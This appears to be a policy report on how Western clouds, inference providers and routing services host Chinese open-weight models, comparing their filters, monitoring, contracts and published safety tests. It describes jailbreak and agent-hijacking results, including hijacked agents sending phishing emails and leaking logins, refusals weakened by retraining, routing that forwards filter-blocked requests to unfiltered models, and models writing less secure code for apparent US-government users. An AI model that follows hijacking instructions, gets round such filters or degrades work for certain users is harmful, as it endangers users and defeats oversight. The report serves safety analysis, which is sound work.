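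On the R1 model card, Microsoft advises customers to use Content Safety with the model, run their own evaluations on their production systems, and consider hiding the reasoning that R1 writes before its answer, since this may be more harmful than the answer itself. DeepSeek's own HarmBench results support the last point.

Microsoft is unusually frank for a seller in calling R1 less aligned and recommending a filter, so it seems odd that any customer can switch the filter off. Some customers may have good reasons to do so. A security company that studies malicious code, for instance, would find a strict filter a nuisance, as Hugging Face did with American models in the summer of 2026. But Microsoft could require an explanation before turning the filter off.

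Microsoft's card for the original R1, titled *DeepSeek-R1*, carries the same warning but lacks much of the safety information. The entries for safety evaluations, known limitations, acceptable use policy and distribution channels all read "The provider has not supplied this information."

This is probably true for acceptable use, since DeepSeek's MIT licence has no rules of use, but it had become misleading for safety evaluations. Microsoft last updated the card in December 2025, and DeepSeek had published a full safety report with the R1 paper that September. A customer who relied on the card would have missed how badly unfiltered R1 did on DeepSeek's own jailbreak test. The card does include 21 rows of scores from DeepSeek for knowledge, mathematics, coding and Chinese.

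Some other fields hold text that doesn't belong there. Under "out of scope use cases", where a buyer would expect a list of uses to avoid, Microsoft repeats the warning about alignment. It also repeats part of that warning under "public data summary", which is meant for describing the training data. Microsoft promises that its documentation for directly sold models will show customers the risks, mitigations and limitations, but for R1 it provides very little beyond a good general warning.

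### The request on Bedrock

A company that builds the same programming assistant on Bedrock faces fewer obstacles at the start. A new customer opens an AWS account, creates a key and runs a few lines of code, according to AWS's *GLM 5*, a guide to using Zhipu's model. The guide covers prices, regions and how much text the model can handle, and refers readers to the developer's model card for more. It has no safety section and no warning like Microsoft's about R1.

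Bedrock has no counterpart to Azure's default filter for these models. Amazon recommends its filtering product, Guardrails, but customers must set it up, decide what it should block and apply it to their own requests. Otherwise, users' questions reach the model and its answers reach users without passing through Guardrails.

AWS says on its security blog that models on Bedrock are "inherently designed with safety mechanisms to prevent harmful outputs" and that customers can add protections. This is a generous description of R1, since DeepSeek advises anyone who offers the model as a service to build a risk control system around it, a job AWS has passed to its customers.

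Amazon also lets customers modify R1 elsewhere and import the result, so a customer could remove the model's refusals and then run the altered version on Amazon's machines. The refusals are the only protection in the table that a customer doesn't have to switch on.

AWS runs one check without the customer's help. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it looks for apparent child sexual abuse material in images that customers send or receive. It may block the request, keep the image for review and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The check applies to the Qwen model on Bedrock that reads images. It doesn't cover written requests, so it doesn't apply to DeepSeek's models, which handle only text.

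If the customer turns on what AWS calls invocation logging, Bedrock also records every request and answer in full, along with the identity under which the customer's software sent the request. AWS says these records belong to the customer and that neither AWS nor any model's developer can see them. It advises customers to set up their own misuse detection and alerts for their administrators. The records would be the small company's best way to find the user who keeps asking about passwords, if it had turned on logging beforehand.

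AWS promises less monitoring. It "may use automated abuse detection mechanisms" to spot violations of its own terms or those of the model's developer. DeepSeek's licence has no rules of use, so for DeepSeek models AWS has only its own rules to enforce. AWS also advertises "zero operator access", a design in which its staff don't have access to customers' requests, apart from the exceptions it lists. This is a strong selling point for a bank or a hospital, but it also limits AWS's ability to notice misuse.

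If the automated detection flags something, AWS may email the address on the customer's account to ask about its use of Bedrock. If the customer has kept logs, it could use them to find the user and close that user's account, but without logs it would have little to tell AWS. AWS may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply.

### Closer monitoring for some American models

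AWS sets stricter conditions for some models than for the Chinese ones. The strictest apply to Claude Fable 5 and its successors, Anthropic's most capable generally available models. New accounts can't use them under the default settings. Bedrock returns an error until the customer sets "data retention" to "aws_review", which allows AWS to keep the customer's requests and lets AWS staff read them.

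AWS keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it afterwards, which makes abuse monitoring possible. Staff may review anything the checks flag. Some large customers can get an exemption under the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program, but only until 31 December 2026.

According to the AWS guide to Fable 5, the service can also block a request before the model starts on it, or stop an answer partway. AWS tells customers to write software that treats refusals as a normal result. On Fable 5, the password request would face a block on the question, the model's own training, a block on the answer and a review up to a month later, while on a DeepSeek model with default settings it would face only the training.

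For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days. It exempts gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and two related models, whose weights OpenAI has published. The list has no retention rule for any Chinese model.

These rules come from AWS's documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate part of its business, as it stood in early November 2026. AWS warns that details can vary by region. The main American documentation, AWS's *Data retention*, was a few weeks newer and agrees on the essentials. It lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as the models that currently require human review, says that most models don't, and refers readers to the abuse detection page for the full list of models that require AWS to keep data. The European version lists only Fable 5 and 5.1, so it may have been out of date.

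AWS's light monitoring is not limited to Chinese models. OpenAI's open-weight models get the same treatment as DeepSeek's, and so do Claude models older than Fable 5, which are closed. A customer can run Claude Opus 4.8 with no data retention.

The better explanation is that AWS mostly does what developers demand. AWS says that some developers require human review "as a condition of access to their models". Anthropic can require this because AWS can't offer Fable without its consent. DeepSeek let anyone offer V4 when it published the model, and it didn't require human review.

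AWS could apply the same rule to a Chinese model on its own initiative, since it already has the classifiers, storage and reviewers. The obstacles are commercial, because many customers choose Bedrock for privacy, and some of them would move to another host of the same weights if only AWS adopted the rule. Exempting less capable models is reasonable in any case, since nobody needs to keep a month of traffic from a small model that summarises support calls. But the case for an exemption weakens as open-weight models approach the ability of the closed models that AWS monitors.

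When AWS launched Fable in June 2026, it told customers that they had to opt in to data sharing, which allowed AWS to pass their requests to Anthropic. Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review. By November AWS had replaced that mode with one in which its own staff do the review, and it says that no content goes to Anthropic. So a developer can require a cloud company to monitor how customers use its model without seeing their data itself. Moonshot could ask for the same in its agreements for K3, and customers would have much less reason to object than if their requests went to Beijing.

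Microsoft lists Claude Mythos Preview on Azure. Anthropic held this model back from general release because of its hacking ability, and it alone decides who gets access, giving priority to defensive security work. DeepSeek has no such role for its models listed there.

### What the contracts leave to the customer

Both cloud companies put most of the responsibility for a model's use on the customer, whichever model it is. AWS states that customers are responsible for what they and their end users put into Bedrock and for the content that comes out. Microsoft makes customers responsible for obeying the law, reading the model's documentation (including its model card), choosing a suitable model and taking measures to follow its rules of use.

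AWS states in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* that it sells the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi, but it classes each of them as "Third-Party Content" that the developer trained. The only additional terms for customers to accept are the open licences that the developers published with the weights, which the document links to.

| Developer | Models in AWS's terms | What the customer accepts besides AWS's own terms |
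|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Six Qwen3 models | The developer's open licence |
| DeepSeek | R1, V3.1, V3.2-Exp | The developer's open licence |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | The developer's open licence |
| MiniMax | M2 | The developer's open licence |

Bedrock has added models since AWS wrote that version, including MiniMax M2.5 and GLM 5 in March 2026, according to AWS's *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS's *Z.AI* (Zhipu's international name) lists four GLM models, up to GLM 5.3. Zhipu has no entry in the version of the terms summarised in the table, but the GLM 5 guide links to a page of licence terms, so a newer version probably includes Zhipu.

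Linking to an open licence is an odd way to regulate customers of a hosted service, because they never receive the files it covers. For example, a customer using DeepSeek on Bedrock can comply with the MIT licence without doing anything.

A cloud company can pass on a developer's usage rules even if the model's weights are public. For gpt-oss, AWS links to OpenAI's usage policy as well as its licence. Microsoft's terms for Black Forest Labs' image models require customers who build them into products to bind their own users to an acceptable use policy, and let Black Forest Labs enforce that requirement itself. DeepSeek and Alibaba could also have attached usage policies to their releases, though users could still have broken them.

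Developers of closed models keep more direct control over customers. AWS's terms for Claude let Anthropic suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy and ask the customer for information, including proof of identity. Canada's Cohere and the American developer Writer can each require AWS to cut off a customer's access. Cohere normally gives the customer 14 days to fix the problem, but can act sooner if it sees a risk of irreparable harm. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no such power over Bedrock customers, and wouldn't know if there was a reason to use it.

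Developers also differ in whether they offer an indemnity, which is a promise to defend a customer against a legal claim and pay the resulting costs. On Bedrock, Anthropic, Cohere, Writer and the French developer Mistral promise, with various exceptions, to defend customers against claims that the model or its output infringes intellectual property. The terms for the Chinese models include no such promise from the developer, and the MIT and Apache licences explicitly disclaim liability. If a publisher sued the small company over text that DeepSeek had reproduced, the company's only protection would be whatever its main agreement with AWS provides.

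Mistral's case shows that an indemnity is possible for models offered this way. AWS sells Mistral's models itself and classes them as Third-Party Content, as it does with the Chinese developers' models, and some of them are open-weight. But the developer must be willing to give an indemnity, and DeepSeek gets no money from Bedrock that might make the risk worthwhile.

These indemnities cover intellectual property claims, not harm that a person does with the model's help. The small company would therefore have no indemnity against claims from the password stealer's victims, whichever of these models it used. Anthropic's terms even require a customer to defend Anthropic against claims that arise from breaches of the usage policy.

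Azure's terms are less clear. Microsoft says that it sells its directly hosted models under its standard Product Terms, but also that the licence provided with each model applies instead of Azure's service terms. For a DeepSeek model, that is the MIT licence again. Microsoft's list of benefits for these models includes support, availability guarantees and documentation of risks, but not an indemnity. Customers who need one would have to find it in their own contract with Microsoft.

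Mistral's indemnity won't defend a customer if the claim arises because the customer interfered with the available filters or failed to turn them on. This gives customers a financial reason to keep the filters running, without anyone having to read their requests. Microsoft could offer similar protection to DeepSeek customers who leave Content Safety on, and AWS could offer it to those who set up Guardrails. Both companies would then take on legal risk for a model whose training data they have never seen.

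## Perplexity, smaller inference providers and routing services

Many smaller Western companies also sell access to Chinese models. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, retrained a DeepSeek model before using it. Inference providers such as Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten mainly run other developers' models, and their published rules are less extensive than Microsoft's. Routing services such as OpenRouter pass each request on to a host that the customer may not have chosen.

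### Perplexity retrains R1

DeepSeek-R1 refused to answer some questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China and gave pro-Chinese answers to others. Perplexity's AI team wrote, as quoted by eWeek, that it could not use R1's reasoning abilities "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". A filter can block an answer but can't supply one that the model withholds, so Perplexity changed the weights. It released the modified model, R1 1776, on 18 February 2025, about three weeks after Western clouds began offering R1. Perplexity sold access to R1 1776 through its Sonar service and also published the weights.

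Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* describes two checks. The company compiled more than 1,000 test questions on sensitive subjects in several languages, and used human reviewers and AI judges to estimate how often the model would dodge a question or give an overly sanitised answer. It also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, on which R1 1776 did about as well as the original model.

Neither check covers misuse, and the card contains no test of whether R1 1776 still refuses to help with weapons, malware or self-harm. This gap matters more than it would for an unmodified model, because Perplexity's main test counted evasion as a failure, so a model that had lost all its caution might have scored very well. R1's political refusals and its refusals of dangerous requests are also in the same weights, and even training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests.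 Perplexity may have avoided this by choosing its training examples carefully, but the card doesn't show whether it did. DeepSeek's own tests showed that R1 admittedly had little caution to begin with.

A host that retrains a model also becomes its developer. A host that runs R1 unchanged can refer customers to DeepSeek's safety report, but that report doesn't cover R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version. Only Perplexity knows exactly what it changed, so it has to run the safety tests, document the results and fix any faults. Depending on the country and the extent of the change, it may also take on a developer's legal duties.

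Perplexity published the model's weights, so, like DeepSeek, it cannot recall them. The model's Hugging Face page shows 57,030 downloads in a single month and lists eleven further fine-tuned versions and twelve compressed ones. Any damage Perplexity did to R1's refusals probably passed to most of these versions.

Retraining could also make a model safer. Perplexity changed the behaviour of a 671-billion-parameter model within weeks of its release, and a host with that ability could presumably also strengthen a model's refusals of dangerous requests. Hosts have less commercial incentive to do so, though, because people notice when a search engine dodges a question about Taiwan but rarely complain that it is too willing to write malware.

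R1 1776 now matters mainly as a precedent, because few hosts, if any, seem to sell it. OpenRouter still has a page for it, but the model's page on Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models on price and speed, has dashes instead of details in several columns.

### What inference providers promise

Suppose the small company with the programming assistant moves from Azure to the inference provider Baseten, and the same user asks for a program that steals passwords. Baseten's *Terms and Conditions* make the customer responsible for "appropriate safety measures, guardrails, and human oversight mechanisms". Baseten describes itself as an infrastructure supplier and says it is not a "developer, provider, or deployer" of AI systems, the roles that carry duties under AI laws. The customer agrees to perform the duties of all three, as far as they apply.

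This is reasonable when the customer uploads its own model and rents machines to run it, because Baseten can't know whether such a model will sort invoices or advise patients. It is less convincing for Baseten's Model APIs, which offer ready-made access to other developers' models. Baseten picks and runs these models, yet the customer's choice among them counts as its own "independent decision to deploy them". These clauses bind only Baseten and its customer, not a regulator or a victim who wants to sue.

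Baseten requires customers to bar their own users from any activity related to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or government intelligence organisations. For decisions in areas such as health care, lending and employment, customers must have a qualified person review the model's output before anyone acts on it. The terms on banned end uses don't mention hacking, so the password stealer would fall under the general duty to obey the law. Baseten may order a customer to remove a model or content that breaks the law or its terms, and may step in itself if it sees a credible risk of harm.

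Together AI has broader but vaguer rules. Its May 2026 terms ban material that is libellous, obscene, harmful to minors or unlawful, and anything that encourages a crime. This would cover the password stealer. Customers are responsible for everything they send and everything the model returns. Together AI can suspend a customer's access if it decides that the customer has broken the terms or that there is a credible risk of harm.

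Together AI also gives a model's terms priority over its own if the two conflict. For a DeepSeek model, those terms are the MIT licence, which allows any use. A customer would have only a weak argument that this permission overrides Together AI's bans, because the licence covers copies of the software and the customer never receives one. Together AI could have avoided the question by giving priority to the stricter rule.

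None of this describes a filter that is on by default. The data policies of Fireworks and Cloudflare, a network company that serves open models through its Workers AI product, don't describe one either. These companies may still have filters that they describe elsewhere or not at all, but a customer shouldn't count on one that the host hasn't promised.

| Host | Filter on by default | Forbidden uses | What the host keeps | Who answers for outputs |
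|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | None described in its terms | Crime, obscenity, libel, harm to minors | No requests or answers if the customer declines storage | The customer |
| Baseten | None promised; the customer must provide guardrails | Unlawful use; weapons and intelligence work | No requests or answers on services it labels zero-retention, with some exceptions | The customer |
| Fireworks | None described in its data policy | Not covered there | No requests or answers for open models by default; 30 days on one interface | Not covered there |
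| Cloudflare | None described in its data policy | Refers to each model's licence | No requests or answers for standard use; metadata | The customer |

These hosts say much more about privacy than about filters. Under *Zero Data Retention*, Fireworks' default policy for open models, requests and answers stay in temporary memory while the model works, or for several minutes if the customer uses caching. Fireworks then keeps only metadata, such as token counts. The exception is its Responses API, an interface designed to match OpenAI's, which stores the whole conversation for 30 days, including the tools the model used, unless the customer turns storage off. A customer's choice of interface can therefore determine whether Fireworks stores its conversations.

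Cloudflare makes a similar promise in *Data usage*. It may keep metadata such as the account, model, time and size of each request. Together AI lets customers refuse prompt storage or training on their data by answering "No" when asked, but this doesn't affect anything it processed earlier.

Together AI also reserves the right to monitor use of its service for breaches of its terms, and to use technical data to look for abuse. If a customer has declined storage, that data excludes the text of the customer's requests. Together AI could still see that an account sent, say, 40,000 requests overnight, but it could not check afterwards what they were about, so a programming assistant with many users would look much the same as a criminal running a script.

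### What zero retention costs

OpenAI faces the same problem with its closed models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, an alternative to the 30-day data retention that Anthropic requires for Fable. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI is testing it with early customers, who either keep their data on their own machines or let OpenAI store it encrypted while they hold the key. The system looks for signs of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal, without the text.

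If Private Safety Processing works, hosts will face less of a trade-off between privacy and abuse monitoring. An inference provider could build something similar for DeepSeek or Kimi, but it would have to pay for the work, and no developer is pressing providers to do it.

Developers of closed models often press for safety measures when other companies sell access to their models. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud, sells access to Anthropic's models alongside others. According to DigitalOcean's *AI Data Privacy*, Anthropic promises to delete requests and answers after the model has responded, except where the law or malicious use requires otherwise, and may run classifiers on them to detect misuse.

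### Two documents for Kimi customers

Databricks, which makes software for storing and analysing business data, offers Moonshot's Kimi models under about a page of additional conditions, its *Terms of Use*. Customers may not use the models or their output to build a competing AI system, and may not remove copyright notices. Databricks warns that the output may be "inaccurate, incomplete, or offensive" and that the models aren't meant to satisfy a customer's legal obligations. It can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach.

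These conditions, written specifically for Kimi, protect Moonshot's business and contain nothing about weapons, malware or filters. Databricks' main customer agreement may cover such things, and the right of suspension also applies to breaches of that agreement. The MIT licence doesn't stop anyone from training a rival on a model's answers, so Databricks either added the rule against doing so itself or accepted it in a deal with Moonshot. Either way, Databricks could just as easily have added a rule against cyberattacks.

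Databricks calls the Kimi models "proprietary", although anyone can download the weights of several of them. It also calls them a "first party offering", evidently meaning that Databricks sells them itself. Customers could misread the phrase, since Moonshot does not run the service and Databricks did not train the models.

The other document is the card for Kimi K3 on NVIDIA's trial service for developers. NVIDIA (2026) makes users responsible for inputs and outputs, and for "implementing guardrails as well as other safety mechanisms" before they deploy K3. It also advises them to test the model further with data from their own use. This is sound advice, but the card gives them little to start from. It lists the training data, the testing data and the collection methods as "undisclosed". It includes K3's scores in reasoning, coding and understanding images, such as 88.3 on Terminal-Bench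 2.1, which tests how well a model works through a computer's command line. A score that high is a reason to ask how K3 responds to a hacker, but the card has no results on refusals, jailbreaks or dangerous abilities.

NVIDIA's model card also lists K3's licence as a "Modified MIT License", a description Moonshot had dropped by the time it released the weights. A host that relied on the card could miss the requirement for a separate agreement with Moonshot.

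### How a routing service picks a host

OpenRouter gives customers a single account and a single programming interface for models from many hosts. For a popular open model, it has to choose among several hosts each time a request arrives. According to the documentation, OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, it normally goes through these steps:

1. It puts hosts that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds first.
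2. Among the cheapest of these, it picks one at random, with odds that depend on price.
3. If that host fails, it tries the others.

The chance of picking a host is inversely proportional to the square of its price. Suppose three reliable hosts offer the same DeepSeek model for $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so the cheapest receives about 73% of requests, the next 18% and the most expensive 8%.

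Safeguards affect this calculation only through their cost. If two hosts are otherwise identical and one charges 10% more to pay for a filter, its weight is 1/1.21, or about 83%, of the other's. The effect is modest but consistently favours the host that spends less.

When a request lets a model use tools, such as searching files or running code, OpenRouter by default ranks hosts by speed, how reliably they complete tool calls, and its own benchmarks. This rule would probably apply to the programming assistant. The documentation doesn't specify whether a request blocked by a host's filter counts as a failed tool call. If it does, a strict filter would lower its host's ranking.

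Customers can override all this by listing the hosts they accept, excluding others or setting a maximum price. They can also state a preferred speed, although OpenRouter doesn't guarantee it. They can require hosts that don't collect data, but the default setting also allows hosts that store requests and may train on them. The documentation describes no setting for choosing hosts by whether they filter harmful requests.

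A customer can also list several models in order of preference. If the first returns an error, OpenRouter sends the request to the next, and by default the errors include "moderation flags for filtered models". This is useful when a filter wrongly blocks a nurse's question about drug doses, but it also means that a dangerous request rejected by a filtered model can go automatically to a model with no filter.

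Some routing services leave customers with less control. Nous Portal, run by the American AI company Nous Research, centrally selects which host receives requests for each model. Customers cannot set their own preferences, according to Nous Research's *Provider routing*.

### Whose safeguards apply

The company with the programming assistant may now depend on several businesses it has never dealt with. DeepSeek trained the model, OpenRouter passes on the requests, and a host such as Baseten runs the model, perhaps on machines rented from a cloud company, as Baseten's terms allow. OpenRouter may send the next request to a different host with a different filter or none. If the customer hasn't excluded DeepSeek's own service, the request may go there, and then DeepSeek can read it.

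Customers on OpenRouter's Business and Enterprise plans can use a special address that keeps all processing in the European Union or in the United States, according to the company's guide to hosts' data policies. Other customers can restrict their requests to hosts they trust, but they have to find out for themselves where those hosts run their machines.

The guide also sorts hosts by what data they keep. "Zero retention" hosts don't routinely store requests after processing them. "Safety Retention" hosts may store them, but only to prevent abuse. The remaining hosts keep data for a stated period, and some may train on it. OpenRouter's routing ignores these differences unless the customer changes the settings. Customers who require zero retention exclude the hosts that keep records to catch abuse. They usually have good reasons, such as protecting their users' secrets or complying with privacy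 rules, but the same setting also helps the person with the stolen passwords.

Moderation is harder to find out about. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) make the customer solely responsible for reading and following each model's own terms. OpenRouter links to those terms but warns that the links may be missing, wrong or out of date. It also gives no warranty about how hosts handle data. It may block any request it considers objectionable but has no obligation to. The only automated screening named in its terms is for known child sexual abuse material and malware. A request to write a new password stealer would probably pass because it contains no known malware.

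OpenRouter does use an AI model to sort requests into categories for its public rankings of what people do with AI. It limits this use to statistics and doesn't store the requests afterwards unless the customer has agreed to logging. A similar model could look for signs of abuse, and OpenRouter is better placed to do this than any single host because it receives every request it routes. In the three-host example, the most expensive host would receive about one request in twelve, too few to reveal much of a pattern.

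The terms also restrict safety testing. Anyone who wants to try jailbreaks through OpenRouter must first apply in writing and wait for approval, often for up to five business days. OpenRouter says that its own and the hosts' monitoring systems will flag unauthorised attempts, so they evidently do some monitoring beyond the screening for known material. Together AI forbids customers to test its services for vulnerabilities, and also bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking". It probably doesn't mean to stop ordinary customers from checking whether their own products refuse questions about making bombs, but the wording doesn't make this clear. Hosts that make customers responsible for safety should say explicitly that customers may test for it.

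### Why the same model can behave differently

Even the weights may differ between hosts. The most common change is quantization, or storing each number with fewer digits. Developers usually train models with 16 bits per number. At that precision, a model with 671 billion parameters, such as R1, needs about 1.3 trillion bytes of memory. It needs half as much at 8 bits and a quarter as much at 4 bits. A host that compresses its copy needs fewer chips and can charge less, so OpenRouter's default method will tend to send it more requests.

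Rounding, or quantization, changes the model slightly. OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts, and it lets customers choose among precision levels, one of which is "unknown". Rounding can also affect a model's refusals, and testing is needed to find out how much and in which direction.

A host that serves a model with low-bit weights may not have changed it. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit weights in mind from the fine-tuning stage onwards, so the model learned to work despite the rounding. A host that serves K3 with 4-bit weights is therefore running it as Moonshot intended. Together AI offers a model labelled "GLM 5.1 FP4", which means 4-bit numbers, but a customer can't tell from the label alone whether Zhipu or Together AI did the rounding. To find out, the customer would have to compare the model with the weights that Zhipu published.

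Hosts also support different settings. If a customer asks for a setting that a host doesn't support, OpenRouter may still send the request there, and the host will ignore the setting. The customer can prevent this by turning on an option that is off by default. Results also vary with how randomly a model chooses its words. Moonshot obtained the K3 scores on NVIDIA's card with particular randomness settings and maximum reasoning effort, so a host with other defaults may get different results.

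Sometimes the customer's own software causes the difference. Moonshot trained K3 on conversations that included the model's earlier reasoning, and NVIDIA tells customers to send back K3's complete previous message, including the reasoning, with each new turn. Many programs keep only the visible answer. K3 would then be working in conditions it wasn't trained for, and its behaviour in a long conversation might not match anything Moonshot tested.

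A customer who allows only one host can still get more than one version of a model. OpenRouter gives the example of DeepInfra, an inference provider that offered DeepSeek-R1 through a standard endpoint (a network address to which software sends requests) and a "turbo" endpoint. A customer who entered "deepinfra" as the only permitted host would be allowing both. To get the same version every time, the customer has to specify the exact endpoint and switch off fallbacks, but the assistant then stops working whenever that endpoint does.

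## What tests show about safety on hosted versions

Testers, like customers, can reach a Chinese open-weight model through the downloaded weights, a Western host or the lab's own service. Results may differ between these routes because each operator adds its own filters, settings and hidden instructions, or adds none. The US government has done the most careful testing so far, mostly on downloaded weights without a filter. Its results apply best to hosts that also add nothing, which is the default on Bedrock. Tests of a named Western host are rare, and the most detailed one comes from a company that sells security products.

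### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published five evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, the last with its British counterpart. Not all of them tested whether a model helps with harmful requests.

| Model | Published | Where it ran | Did the testers check its refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
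| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Downloaded weights | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not stated | No, only its political censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Servers the testers ran | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Downloaded weights | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | A hosted copy; host not named | Only for hacking |

In the DeepSeek evaluation, the testers made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, answered 94% of them, while the American reference models answered 8%. The testers also ran the models as agents in a simulated environment and tried to derail them with malicious instructions, an attack called agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails,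 ran malware or passed on users' login details.

The comparison was not quite equal. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). It couldn't do that with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are private, so the figures for those two models presumably include the effect of any filters that OpenAI and Anthropic had switched on. Filters probably don't explain the whole gap, though, because the American models also included the open-weight gpt-oss.

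In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, the original R1 did similarly badly without DeepSeek's filter and far better with it. The 94% figure is therefore a reasonable warning to customers of a host that adds no filter, but a poor guide to DeepSeek's own service.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded Zhipu's model from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. It used a version with 8 bits per number, because Zhipu itself seems to serve that one, and reproduced two of Zhipu's benchmark scores to check the set-up. CAISI added no filters to GLM-5.2 or to two comparison models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but tested GPT-5.5 and three Claude Opus models with filters on, as the public gets them. It notes that it didn't use Zhipu's or DeepSeek's own interfaces or any other host, where results might differ, especially on safeguards.

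GLM-5.2 did better than the earlier DeepSeek models, but unevenly. The testers gave it 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak. They then gave it ten tasks that asked it to turn a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack, with no malicious purpose stated. It never refused, even though each task could run to 300 messages. GLM-5.2 seems to react more to a request's stated purpose than to the work itself. The programming assistant might therefore refuse a blunt request for a password stealer but write the same program if the user presented it as ordinary engineering.

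GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. This matters less on a hosted service, where customers can't change the weights unless the host offers fine-tuning or lets them import a modified copy, as Amazon does for R1. The results are probably close to what a customer of an unfiltered host would get, although 30 requests and ten tasks are small samples.

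These comparisons are also the nearest thing to a government safeguard test of DeepSeek V4. CAISI (2026) had evaluated V4 Pro in the spring, but only for ability and cost, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. A host that adopted V4 in May had no published safety results from either CAISI or DeepSeek.

There is less evidence on Kimi. CAISI measured K2 Thinking's abilities and how often its answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English). It didn't report any tests of how the model responds to dangerous requests.

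CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. They first published the assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so they can't have tested a copy from the public download. They say that K3's hosting set-up limited them to a selection of their hacking tests, but they don't name the host. If they used Moonshot's own service, any filter Moonshot ran there also failed to stop these attempts.

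This matters more for K3 than it did for R1, because K3 is much better at hacking. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11. The strongest American models averaged 28.5, but UK AISI and CAISI had turned off the filters on the closed ones, so the public can't easily get that performance from them. The simulated network had no defenders, which makes it easier to attack than most real ones.

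### Booz Allen's test of code

A model can also do harm by answering ordinary requests badly. In May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen, which sells AI evaluation services, tested whether coding models write less secure programs when the user appears to work for the US government. Its report, *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), covers four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. The testers gave each model the same coding tasks twice, changing only a phrase that described the user, and scored the programs for flaws an attacker could exploit. In a separate test they asked for software that Beijing would oppose, such as a communications app for Uyghurs abroad.

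| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a "US federal agency" | Refusals of tasks Beijing would oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Only Qwen3-Coder shows a large effect. Booz Allen gives the percentages without margins of error, and DeepSeek's 5% may well be due to chance. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including Claude. That is hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's recommendation to ban Chinese models as a class from government work, at least on grounds of code quality.

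In the technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?*, Booz Allen also says that it scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. That is about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and many descriptions of the user. The scores therefore cover only the programs that a model agreed to write.

Booz Allen paired each China-related task with an otherwise identical one about Russia. In the appendix, it says that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in all cases. That can't be right as it stands, because DeepSeek refused only 8% of the China-related tasks.

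Where the models ran is also unclear. Booz Allen lists both cloud interfaces and locally hosted copies among the conditions it varied, but a company representative told Fox News that the team had accessed the Chinese models online instead of downloading them. Neither the main report nor the appendix names the hosts.

Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher who previously worked at the think tank RAND, told Fox News that models accessed online may be more prone to bias. The company that runs an online service can add hidden instructions or a political filter, as DeepSeek did with its standard on "local policies" for R1. If Booz Allen used the labs' own services, some of the refusals may have come from such additions, and a customer on Azure or Bedrock might never see those refusals. If it used Western hosts, Heim's objection is much weaker, because those hosts have little reason to enforce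 Chinese political rules.

The models' written reasoning doesn't show whether a rule comes from training or from hidden instructions added by the host. In one example, MiniMax M2.5 cited a ban on military work "according to my instructions" and then wrote the code anyway. Booz Allen interprets this as a rule learnt in training, but a model could refer to its host's hidden instructions in the same words.

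Heim called the study credible, but he doubted that the security difference is large in practice and found it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted the behaviour on purpose. Lukasz Olejnik, a senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural, since a real government employee would be unlikely to announce that they work for the FBI, and that the evidence doesn't support claims about Chinese models in general. Heim's answer to the point about unnatural prompts is that coding agents increasingly read whole projects, and a licence notice at the top of a file can reveal which agency owns it without the user typing anything.

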